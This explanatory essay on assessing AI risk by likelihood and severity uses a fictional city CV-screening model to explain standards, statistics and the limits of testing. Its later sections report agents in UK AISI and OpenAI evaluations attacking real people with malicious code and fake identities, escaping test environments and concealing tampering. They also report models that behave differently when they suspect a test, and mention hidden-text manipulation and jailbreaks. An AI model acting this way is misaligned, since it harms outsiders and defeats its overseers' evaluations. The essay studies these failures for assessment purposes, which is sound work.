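# Assessing the risks of AI systems by likelihood and impact, with expert, legal and ethical advice

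## What a risk assessment of an AI system does

A risk assessment of an AI system is a structured attempt to find out what harm the system could do, how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Someone must then use the results to decide whether to build, buy or switch off the system, or whether to change how people work with it. Engineers assessed dams, reactors and aircraft this way long before language models existed, and AI developers and regulators have adopted much of their vocabulary.

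In a fictional example, a large city government receives 40,000 job applications a year. It has bought a screening system from a software company, built around a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The model summarises each CV and gives it a score, which a recruiter sees before deciding whether to take the applicant further.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is something about a system or its use that could lead to harm, meaning damage to people, their rights, property, institutions or the environment. For example, language models sometimes invent facts, which is a hazard. The city's model might write in its summary of a nurse's CV that the nurse's licence has lapsed, when the CV doesn't mention a lapse. The nurse loses nothing if the recruiter ignores the summary and reads the CV, but loses a chance at a job if the recruiter rejects the application because of the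 invented lapse. The possibility of that rejection is a risk.

An entry in a list of risks has to name an event and a victim before an assessor can estimate how often the event will happen and how much damage it will do. "The model invents facts" is too broad to rate for severity, because the invented fact could be that someone has a certain hobby or that they were fired for theft.

Likelihood is how probable a stated harmful event is over a stated period or number of uses. The period matters because one wrongful rejection per 2,000 applications sounds rare but means 20 people a year in this city. Severity, which many frameworks call impact or consequence, is how bad the harm is if it happens. Risk is the combination of the two. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, likewise defines risk by combining how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.

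The formula came from engineering safety. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Dutch planners designed their sea defences using expected loss, the probability of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same measure in 1975. Product safety standards use the same two terms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how to include safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, trace the wording of Article 3(2) to this technical tradition, which relies on someone being able to do the calculation. Nathalie Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, likewise describes the AI Act as product safety legislation "at heart". In places the Act fits this tradition poorly, because it also protects fundamental rights, and there is no obvious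 unit for measuring harm to dignity.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, gives a widely used rival definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives belong to the organisation. The city loses almost nothing when it wrongly rejects a nurse, because it hires the next person in a long queue. If its only objective is to fill posts quickly and cheaply, the nurse's loss barely counts as a risk. So a city that follows ISO 31000 has to include fair treatment of applicants in its objectives or borrow a definition that starts from harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for the most capable general-purpose models. It keeps the step-by-step structure of ISO 31000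 but gives Guide 51 priority on content.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a position between the two. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, allows for both good and bad consequences, as ISO does. But its list of those who can suffer harm starts with individuals, groups and communities, followed by organisations, society and the planet.

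Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains once they are in place. Suppose that 1 summary in 200, or 200 summaries a year, contains a false statement that bears on the job, and that recruiters reject 1 in 10 of the applicants affected because of it. The inherent risk is then 20 wrongful rejections a year. The city now requires recruiters to open the CV itself before they reject anyone, and it estimates that this catches three errors in four. The residual risk is therefore 5 wrongful rejections a year.

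Both figures are less certain than they look. The inherent figure depends on what the assessor treats as a safeguard. In arriving at 20, the assessor already assumed that a recruiter would overlook or disregard most of the false statements. If the city rejected people automatically based on the score, the figure could be much higher. The residual figure depends on the safeguard working. ISO warns that controls, its word for safeguards, "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, a recruiter who has to clear 300 applications by Friday may open every file without reading any of them.

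### From identifying risks to reviewing them

ISO 31000 sets out the usual order of work for any organisation and any kind of risk. It is guidance only, and ISO offers no certification against it. ISO uses the term "risk assessment" for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and treats treatment and review as parts of the wider process of risk management. Everyday usage is looser and can include these later steps. An assessment has little value if nobody acts on it or revisits it.

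Before the first step, the city decides what it is assessing (which posts, over what period), how it will measure likelihood and severity, and how much risk it is prepared to take. ISO places these criteria at the start but allows them to be amended later. The order matters because a city that picks its threshold after seeing the estimate can always pick one slightly above it.

Identifying risks means finding and describing them, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. The city faces other risks besides the invented facts. The model may score people lower for a career break, and so penalise parents. An applicant may hide instructions to the model in white text on a white page. The software company may replace the model overnight with a newer version that scores differently. Recruiters are also a source of risk because, as NIST observes, people often assume AI systems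 are more objective than humans, whether or not they are.

In the analysis, the city estimates how likely and how severe each event is, assesses how well the existing safeguards work, and records how confident it is. It also needs a human baseline. Recruiters who skim 40,000 CVs without a model misread some of them, and the city should attribute to the system only the harm beyond that. NIST lists the human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, because AI systems do the work differently from the people they replace and make different mistakes. ISO notes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques.

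Evaluation compares the estimates with the criteria. To do this, many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into one rating. ISO names five possible outcomes: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, keep the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. Organisations probably neglect the last one most. If the city reconsidered its objectives, it might find that it never needed a score and that a summary alone would save nearly as much time.

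Treatment means doing something about the risk, and the ISO list of options is broader than the word suggests. The city could:

- avoid the risk by not using the model;
- remove its source, for instance by switching off the summaries;
- lower the likelihood of a wrongful rejection by showing the relevant passage of the CV beside each statement in the summary;
- lower the severity by letting rejected applicants ask for a second reading before the post is filled;
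- share the risk through insurance or a contract under which the software company pays any claims;
- keep the risk, knowingly;
- take on more of it for the sake of some benefit, such as faster hiring across all departments.

Insurance protects the city's budget but does not help the nurse. Ziosi and colleagues therefore use the term "risk mitigation" instead of "treatment" and leave out transfer and acceptance, because neither reduces harm. Treatments can also create new risks. For example, recruiters who see a source passage beside every statement may trust the summaries too much and stop opening the CVs.

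The last step is review, after which the cycle starts again. NIST points out that measurements taken early in a system's life may differ from later ones, and that laboratory results may differ from those in real use. In practice, organisations often skip this step. CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, a guide to "responsible AI" assessments from Australia's national science agency, lists one-off assessments and subjective ratings as common weaknesses. For the city, a new model version or a change in who applies would be an obvious reason to review the risks again.

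NIST's framework describes a similar process, divided into four functions. NIST applies "govern" (policies, roles and accountability) to every stage of an organisation's risk management, and applies the other three to particular systems. "Map" corresponds roughly to setting the context and identifying risks, "measure" to analysing them, and "manage" to deciding what to do about them and following up. This order will be familiar to organisations that already use ISO 31000.

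Both documents are changing. ISO has a third edition of its standard in draft, but the 2018 text still applies. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment. The draft is called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence", and it keeps the four functions.

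### One line of a risk register

Organisations keep the results in a risk register, a table with one row for each risk. Layouts vary. The example below shows a single row, displayed vertically. It combines the elements of an ISO analysis with the main items that ISO expects in a treatment plan: who is accountable, what they will do, by when, and how anyone will know whether it worked.

| Field | The city's entry |
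|---|---|
| Hazard | The model puts false statements into CV summaries |
| Harmful event | A recruiter rejects a qualified applicant because of a false statement |
| Likelihood before safeguards | 20 applicants a year (1 in 2,000 applications) |
| Severity | The applicant loses a chance at a job and probably never learns why |
| Existing safeguard | Recruiters must open the CV before rejecting anyone |
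| Likelihood after safeguards | 5 applicants a year (1 in 8,000 applications) |
| Confidence | Low: staff checked 400 summaries and found 2 errors; the other inputs are guesses |
| Risk threshold | No more than 2 applicants a year |
| Decision | Treat further |
| Treatment | Show the CV passage beside each statement in the summary |
| Risk owner | Head of recruitment |
| Test of success | A new check of 2,000 summaries and the decisions that followed, within three months |
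| Next review | After any change of model, and at least once a year |

The confidence entry is the most worth reading, because without it readers could mistake "5 applicants a year" for a measurement. That figure was estimated by multiplying two errors in a small sample by one guess about how recruiters react to false statements and another about how carefully they read.

ISO defines a risk owner as a person with both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. A junior analyst who maintains the register but cannot suspend the system does not qualify. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, describes how registers for individual systems feed into a risk profile of the whole organisation. In the city's case, the senior officials who control the budget would see the risk of wrongful rejections alongside risks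 such as ransomware and flooded tunnels.

### Who assesses, and what depends on the result

EU law distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it (or has it developed) and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The company can test the model on thousands of CVs, but it does not know whether the city's recruiters read past the score, which the city can observe. The city, in turn, may never learn how the company tested the model. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system and may not disclose how they measured its risks. Deployers may also fail to notice that their own use carries risks the developer never considered.

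Some governments have built tools for assessing the risks of AI systems. CSIRO mentions the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which is used to identify the risks of automated decision-making, and an assurance framework that New South Wales made mandatory for state agencies developing AI.

Regulators also assess risk, usually for whole classes of use. When the EU's legislators wrote the AI Act, they sorted AI systems into levels of risk, with stricter rules for higher levels. The European Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it judges the use to be at least as risky as those already listed. Providers and deployers can also use their own assessments to argue that a listed system poses no significant risk and should not be classed as high-risk. Gasiola and colleagues say this creates an obvious temptation to choose a measurement method that puts the system in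 a lower class, which they call "risk hacking". They add that the Commission has not published a specific method for calculating risk, which makes risk hacking easier.

These judgements help a developer decide whether to release a model, and a buyer decide whether to sign the contract, ask for changes first, or reject it. They also inform whether to keep using a system that is already deployed. NIST advises that where severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage the risk.

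The city is far from that point, but it still faces hard questions about its register line. How good can the estimates be when the best evidence so far is two errors in 400 summaries and the next version of the model may behave differently? What do legal and ethical advice add, given that five wrongful rejections a year might be unlawful if most of the five are over 55, and might be unfair even if they were lawful? Should the head of recruitment, the elected council, a regulator or the job applicants decide that two a year is tolerable and five is not?

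## Defining and estimating likelihood

A probability depends on the event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The forecast might mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain that day is almost certain. They apply the same point to AI. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year can be high, because it accumulates across all users and days of use.

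### Fixing the event

The city's register line covers false statements in general. A rarer and more serious case is a summary that falsely states that an applicant has a criminal record. To estimate how likely this is, the city first has to decide what to count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such questions: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S stands for the subject at risk, O for the opportunity for harm, R for the risk event and T for the timeframe. The city could ask, "Among applicants whose CVs the model summarises, how many get a summary with an invented criminal record per calendar year?"

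Filling in the template requires choices that a vague entry would leave unstated. Someone who applies for six posts could count once or six times. An invented arrest without a conviction may or may not count as a criminal record. A false record that the recruiter spots and ignores should be counted if the city wants to know how often the model fails, but not if it wants to know how many people lose a chance at a job.

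The choice of unit alone can change a likelihood estimate several-fold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two valid estimates of how often users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, one seven times the other: 0.07% of the people active in a given week and 0.01% of messages.

### From one application to a whole year

Suppose the model invents a criminal record once in 100,000 applications, and call this probability p. The chance that a given application goes through without an invented record is then 1 − p. If the applications are independent, meaning that a failure on one makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, the chance that n applications all go through cleanly is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

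1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the city's 40,000 applications a year, this comes to about 33%. The average number of cases is n × p, or 0.4 a year. The table applies the same formula to other periods, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Event | Applications | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A particular application leads to an invented criminal record | 1 | 0.001% |
| At least one case in a working day | 160 | 0.16% |
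| At least one case in a year | 40,000 | 33% |
| At least one case during a five-year contract | 200,000 | 86% |

The formula assumes that every application carries the same risk, which is unrealistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a version in which each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted output. Suppose that only 400 applicants a year are at risk, all of whom have worked in prisons or courts, and that each faces a chance of 1 in 1,000. The city's chance of at least one case is still about 33%, but that figure does not show that each of these 400 people faces a hundred times the average risk.

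Assuming that failures are independent is more dangerous. The software company may ship an update that makes the model confuse "worked with offenders" with "offender", and the model would then misjudge every similar CV in the same week. Suppose such an update has a 1% chance of arriving in any year and would affect 40 applicants. The average is again 0.4 cases a year, but the chance of at least one case drops from 33% to 1%, and a year with the update would have 40 cases. If failures were independent, 40 cases in a year would be practically impossible. A city that knew only the average could not tell whether to prepare for an occasional apology or for a scandal. Several years without a case would not settle the question, because a rare faulty update would also leave most years without one.

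### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"Once in 100,000 applications" can describe a frequency, meaning the share of failures in a very long run of similar CVs, with the same model and the same instructions. Next year's model update is a single event, so someone who gives it a 1% chance of being faulty is stating a degree of belief, meaning how strongly they expect a fault given what they know. Risk registers routinely mix the two kinds of probability, which does little harm as long as each entry records where its number came from.

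Assessors also need to separate two kinds of uncertainty, chance variation and epistemic uncertainty. Chance variation remains even if the city knows the failure rate exactly. At a rate of one in 100,000, about 67 years in 100 would have no invented criminal records, 27 would have one and 6 would have two or more. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as nobody at the city knowing whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but not chance variation.

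Averaging over epistemic uncertainty too early gives wrong answers. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model invents a record once in 1,000 applications, and a 90% chance that it practically never does. The average rate is one in 10,000, which gives a 98% chance of at least one case in a year, but the correct answer is 10%. Most likely there will be no cases, but if the higher rate is right, about 40 people will get a false record. Running the calculation once for each plausible rate and then weighting the results by their probabilities avoids this error.

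The likelihood the city should enter for an event that has never happened depends on how it defines probability. Gasiola and colleagues write that a frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may put it at zero. This is a little unfair, since most frequentists would also report a range. A Bayesian, who treats probability as degree of belief, starts with a prior (an estimate made before seeing the data) and revises it, arriving at a figure above zero. A prior of exactly zero would be a mistake, because revising means multiplying the prior by the strength of the evidence, and the result would remain zero however many cases occurred.

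When the data contain no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Laplace's rule of succession uses a prior in which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. It estimates the chance of failure on the next test, after n clean ones, as 1/(n + 2). For 3,000 clean tests that is about one in 3,000, or 13 cases a year in the city. Nobody seriously thought that the model might invent criminal records for half of all applicants, so an assessor with a more sensible prior would get a lower estimate. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which also makes it harder to pick the convenient one. An assessor can then use the upper end of the range to be cautious, or the lower end if more worried about needless regulation.

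### What a clean test run supports

The upper end is easy to work out. Suppose staff run 3,000 test CVs through the model and find no invented criminal record. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

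For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 0.1%, or up to 40 invented criminal records a year in this city. To support a claim of one in 100,000, the staff would need about 300,000 clean tests, more than seven years' worth of applications. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, an assumption that often fails with AI systems. Three thousand light rewordings of the same 50 CVs provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. The rule also assumes that the staff notice every failure. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper from medicine, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the city's checkers catch only half of the invented records, the bound doubles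 to 80 a year.

A similar calculation, adapted for samples with failures, applies to the register line on false statements. For two errors in 400 summaries, the usual 95% interval is about 0.06% to 1.8%, or 24 to about 720 false summaries a year. Even if the register's two guesses about recruiters are exactly right, the estimate of 5 wrongful rejections becomes a range from fewer than 1 to 18. That range includes the threshold of 2, so the head of recruitment cannot tell from this sample whether the system passes. Ten errors in 2,000 summaries would be the same error rate, but the range would narrow to between 2.4 and 9 wrongful rejections, and the system would fail because the whole range is above the threshold.

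Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for a way to avoid needing enormous test sets. They measured how probable an unwanted output was for each query, even when a single try would almost always produce a harmless answer. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values from a small test and extended it. Using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological instructions, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. They depend on the particular test set and on test queries coming from the same mix as real ones. A factor of ten is too coarse for a city with a threshold of 2, but it is more useful to a developer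 who tests on at most a few thousand queries and then has to answer billions a day.

### Where the evidence comes from

News-based incident counts are the most accessible evidence about AI failures, but the worst suited to estimating likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles. They also counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in a monitor that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles automatically from the news. These counts have no denominator. They can rise because AI systems do more harm per use, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise partly reflects media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also describes an opposite bias, in which individual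 failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine.

An incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and reports it. The editors or their software must then find the report and judge that it fits their definition. The case of the city's nurse is missed at the first step, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, slow harms also go unrecorded, because growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

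Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users who had sought support. For 2024, they found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database, but estimated from usage figures that there were about 2.4 million such conversations. That estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's percentages to every company's chatbot, but it would have to be about a million times too high for the database count to be right. For 2025, the estimate rose to 4 million. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Anyone looking only at the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous per use. However, the researchers' uncertainty model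 gives their more favourable reading a weight of only 59%.

Proportions within a database are no more reliable than totals. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public reports about AI agents, systems that act through software tools. Of the records in which a generative AI agent had itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but the figure was 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to calculate failure rates from their data. Drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale, the guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the earlier trials, even though this can overstate the frequency.

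Incident databases are a good source of hazards the city hadn't thought of, and they give a minimum for the harm that has already occurred. A search that finds no incidents is very weak evidence that harm is unlikely.

Base rates are easier to get from the process being replaced. The city could have two recruiters re-read 1,000 of last year's files and count how often a colleague misread a qualification or overlooked a licence. The result is a realistic starting point for estimating how often the system will make ordinary mistakes, and the city needs it anyway as its human baseline. It is less useful for estimating how often the system will invent criminal records, because recruiters seldom do that.

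Tests have a known number of attempts and, if someone has written the cases for the purpose, known correct answers, but their failure rates can differ from those in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that a version of its GPT-5 model gave satisfactory responses in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, as it warns readers, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. A test that is good at finding weaknesses is usually a poor basis for estimating likelihood, unless someone also knows how often such hard cases occur.

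Logs from use avoid that problem, and the city's logs would cover 40,000 real applications after a year. But rare events are hard to find in them. Suppose an automated checker looks for invented criminal records and wrongly flags 1% of clean summaries. It would raise about 400 false alarms a year and find, on average, 0.4 real cases, so someone has to read the flagged cases before they are counted. OpenAI compares its searches to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

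Logs are more useful if they include near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to aviation, where crews confidentially report errors even if they caused no harm. The city could add a button for recruiters to report false statements they caught in time. That would measure the model's failures separately from the recruiters' carelessness, although recruiters who don't open the CV won't catch the false statements. Logs are also only available after real applicants have been exposed to the risk. Before launch, the city has to rely on tests and base rates, and on expert judgement where those are insufficient.

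### Words such as "unlikely"

Many assessments contain no numbers. Under Australian Government guidance on AI, for instance, agencies rate likelihood using a list of descriptors, record their assumptions, and choose the higher risk rating when in doubt. Descriptors are quick to use and avoid the false precision of an estimate like "5 applicants a year", but readers disagree about what the descriptors mean.

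*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies and reports that people read "unlikely" as about 20% on average and "very unlikely" as about 12%. Individual readings vary widely, even among experts. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Patients can overestimate risks described in words. In a study of 120 people taking statins, described in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, against 2.1% for those who saw the equivalent number.

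Organisations often respond with a table that gives each word a numerical range, but the tables differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. A bigger problem is that many readers don't look at the tables. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With the words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised this only to 39%, and fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. "Unlikely", one of the most useful words in a risk register, gave the worst results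 of the four phrases tested.

Brackets take little effort to add, and the evidence for them is good enough that any register with verbal ratings should use them. However, people still gave a best estimate outside the range 18% of the time when it was shown to them.

Drafting a register with a language model adds a complication, because models and people can attach different probabilities to the same words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do but mostly gave higher values. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. People also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50%, so it is best left out of a register.

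Numerical ranges don't help if the event is vaguely defined. On the IPCC's scale, an invented criminal record is "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) for a single application, at the upper edge of "unlikely" (below 33%) for a year, and "likely" (above 66%) for a five-year contract. The scale is also too coarse at its low end for a system that handles thousands of cases. Per application, "exceptionally unlikely" would cover failure rates that produce 0.4 cases a year and 360 cases a year. The city would do better to define its terms by the number of people affected and print the range every time, for example "rare (fewer than 1 applicant a year)" and "occasional (1 to 10 applicants a year)".

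## When tests are a poor guide to behaviour in use

Any likelihood estimate based on tests depends on the tests resembling use. If the city's staff run 3,000 test CVs through the model and find no invented criminal record, that result limits next year's failure rate only if real CVs are like the test CVs, the software company doesn't change the model, recruiters use it as the testers did, and the model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. The confidence interval won't show that one of these conditions has failed, because it covers only the error from testing too few cases.

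### Inputs the tests left out

Test results for an AI system that reads text are hard to extend to untested inputs, because texts can't be ordered on a single scale as weights can. An engineer who loads a beam with 5 tonnes and then with 10 can infer fairly confidently how it will behave under 7. But a CV can arrive in any language or layout, list a job title that did not exist last year, or mention a conviction that belongs to the applicant's client, and nobody can say which tested CVs it falls between. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however thorough the testing was.

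Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect a model's output. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes a finding from April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. A recruiter who types "this one looks weak, doesn't she?" may therefore get a harsher summary than one who asks for strengths and weaknesses. The city can fix the wording and test it if recruiters only press a button, but if they can type freely, a test with one standard prompt covers a small part of what they will type.

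The mix of inputs can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the model misreads 1 in 10,000 ordinary CVs, but 1 in 500 CVs with translated foreign certificates. If translated certificates make up 1% of applications, the city gets about 5 misreadings a year. If a recruitment drive abroad raises their share to 10%, the city gets about 12 a year.

Deliberate misuse is harder to allow for, because people who want a failure will search for ways to cause it. An applicant who discovers that hidden text raises the score the model gives may post the trick on a jobs forum, and a failure that had happened once in a year could then happen every day. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests, and the technique worked against the best-defended systems. Withstanding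 past attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand new ones.

### Updates and abilities found late

A provider can replace a model behind an unchanged product name without telling its customers, and the new model can behave very differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. An assessor could not have predicted either change from the earlier model's result.

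Ordinary chat changes less, but still enough to matter. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, compares rates of misbehaviour in real use between model versions. OpenAI tracked 20 categories, such as lying about tool use, and found that the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of them.

Some abilities are discovered only after release, because testers did not look for them or did not give the model enough resources to show them. UK AISI found that standard evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability. Testers can also miss an ability by not checking for it. For example, a recruiter might discover that a hiring system will guess which applicants are likely to take parental leave. The test report will not mention this if nobody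 at the software company tested for it.

A score of zero can also reflect a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in the UK AISI exercises. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the model's written reasoning, the main reason they found for its stopping was practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies could get past them.

### Agents that act over many steps

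An agent working through a long task keeps meeting situations that its earlier actions created, so testers cannot list them in advance. Small risks also add up, so a 1 in 10,000 chance per step becomes about 2% over 200 steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the US think tank CSIS, warns that short benchmarks may miss what happens when a model has long-running goals, conflicting instructions or tools.

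Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI was running a routine evaluation of how well models carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

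Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 runs with that model. This figure is nearly worthless as an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. All of this probably raised the figure. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The incident does establish that the behaviour is possible, and UK AISI says it had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

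In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published a replay of the incident, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 details which showed that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, it attacked in only 3 runs in 25.

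Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and action. Either way, questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing what it does. If the city asks its model whether career breaks should count against applicants, the city still has to compare the scores of CVs with and without a break.

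Other developers had similar incidents. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes an August report in which OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left restricted test environments, worked with other agents and tampered with company systems, sometimes trying to conceal what they had done. The behaviour culminated in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) and another four in October. Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

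Most of these cases come from testing or internal work, but there is some evidence that they are relevant to ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents and says that most of them probably happened during real use. None of these sources gives the rate at which such incidents occur.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the UK AISI exercises, and Opus 5.5 did not deliver malicious code in any of its 300 runs. By the rule of three, that would put its true rate below 1%. But the newer models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests.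 The 1% bound applies to a model that often suspects it is being tested, but the assessor needs to know how the model behaves when it has no such suspicion.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. A model that treats its victims as fictional may attack more readily, so Astra's rate of 32% could be too high. It would still be a mistake to excuse the behaviour on these grounds, because models sometimes describe real situations as simulated. Mythos 5 did so with its real target, often for reasons that the researchers judged plainly invalid, and OpenAI has reported that models express the belief that they are in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. UK AISI advises treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model states that nothing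 is real.

Test CVs look much like real ones, so the city's screening model has fewer cues that it is being tested. Staff should still avoid test CVs with placeholder names such as "Jane Test", and batches of 50 that differ only in the surname.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If the tests do resemble use, the remaining problem is scale. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

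Even a very small p can be measured for one exact sentence without generating any answers. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and multiplying these probabilities through the sentence gives the chance of that sentence. This method misses other wordings of the same content. For example, "convicted of theft" and "has a theft conviction" have separate probabilities, though either would harm an applicant equally. To count all harmful answers, the researchers had to generate hundreds of answers per query, which takes far more computation.

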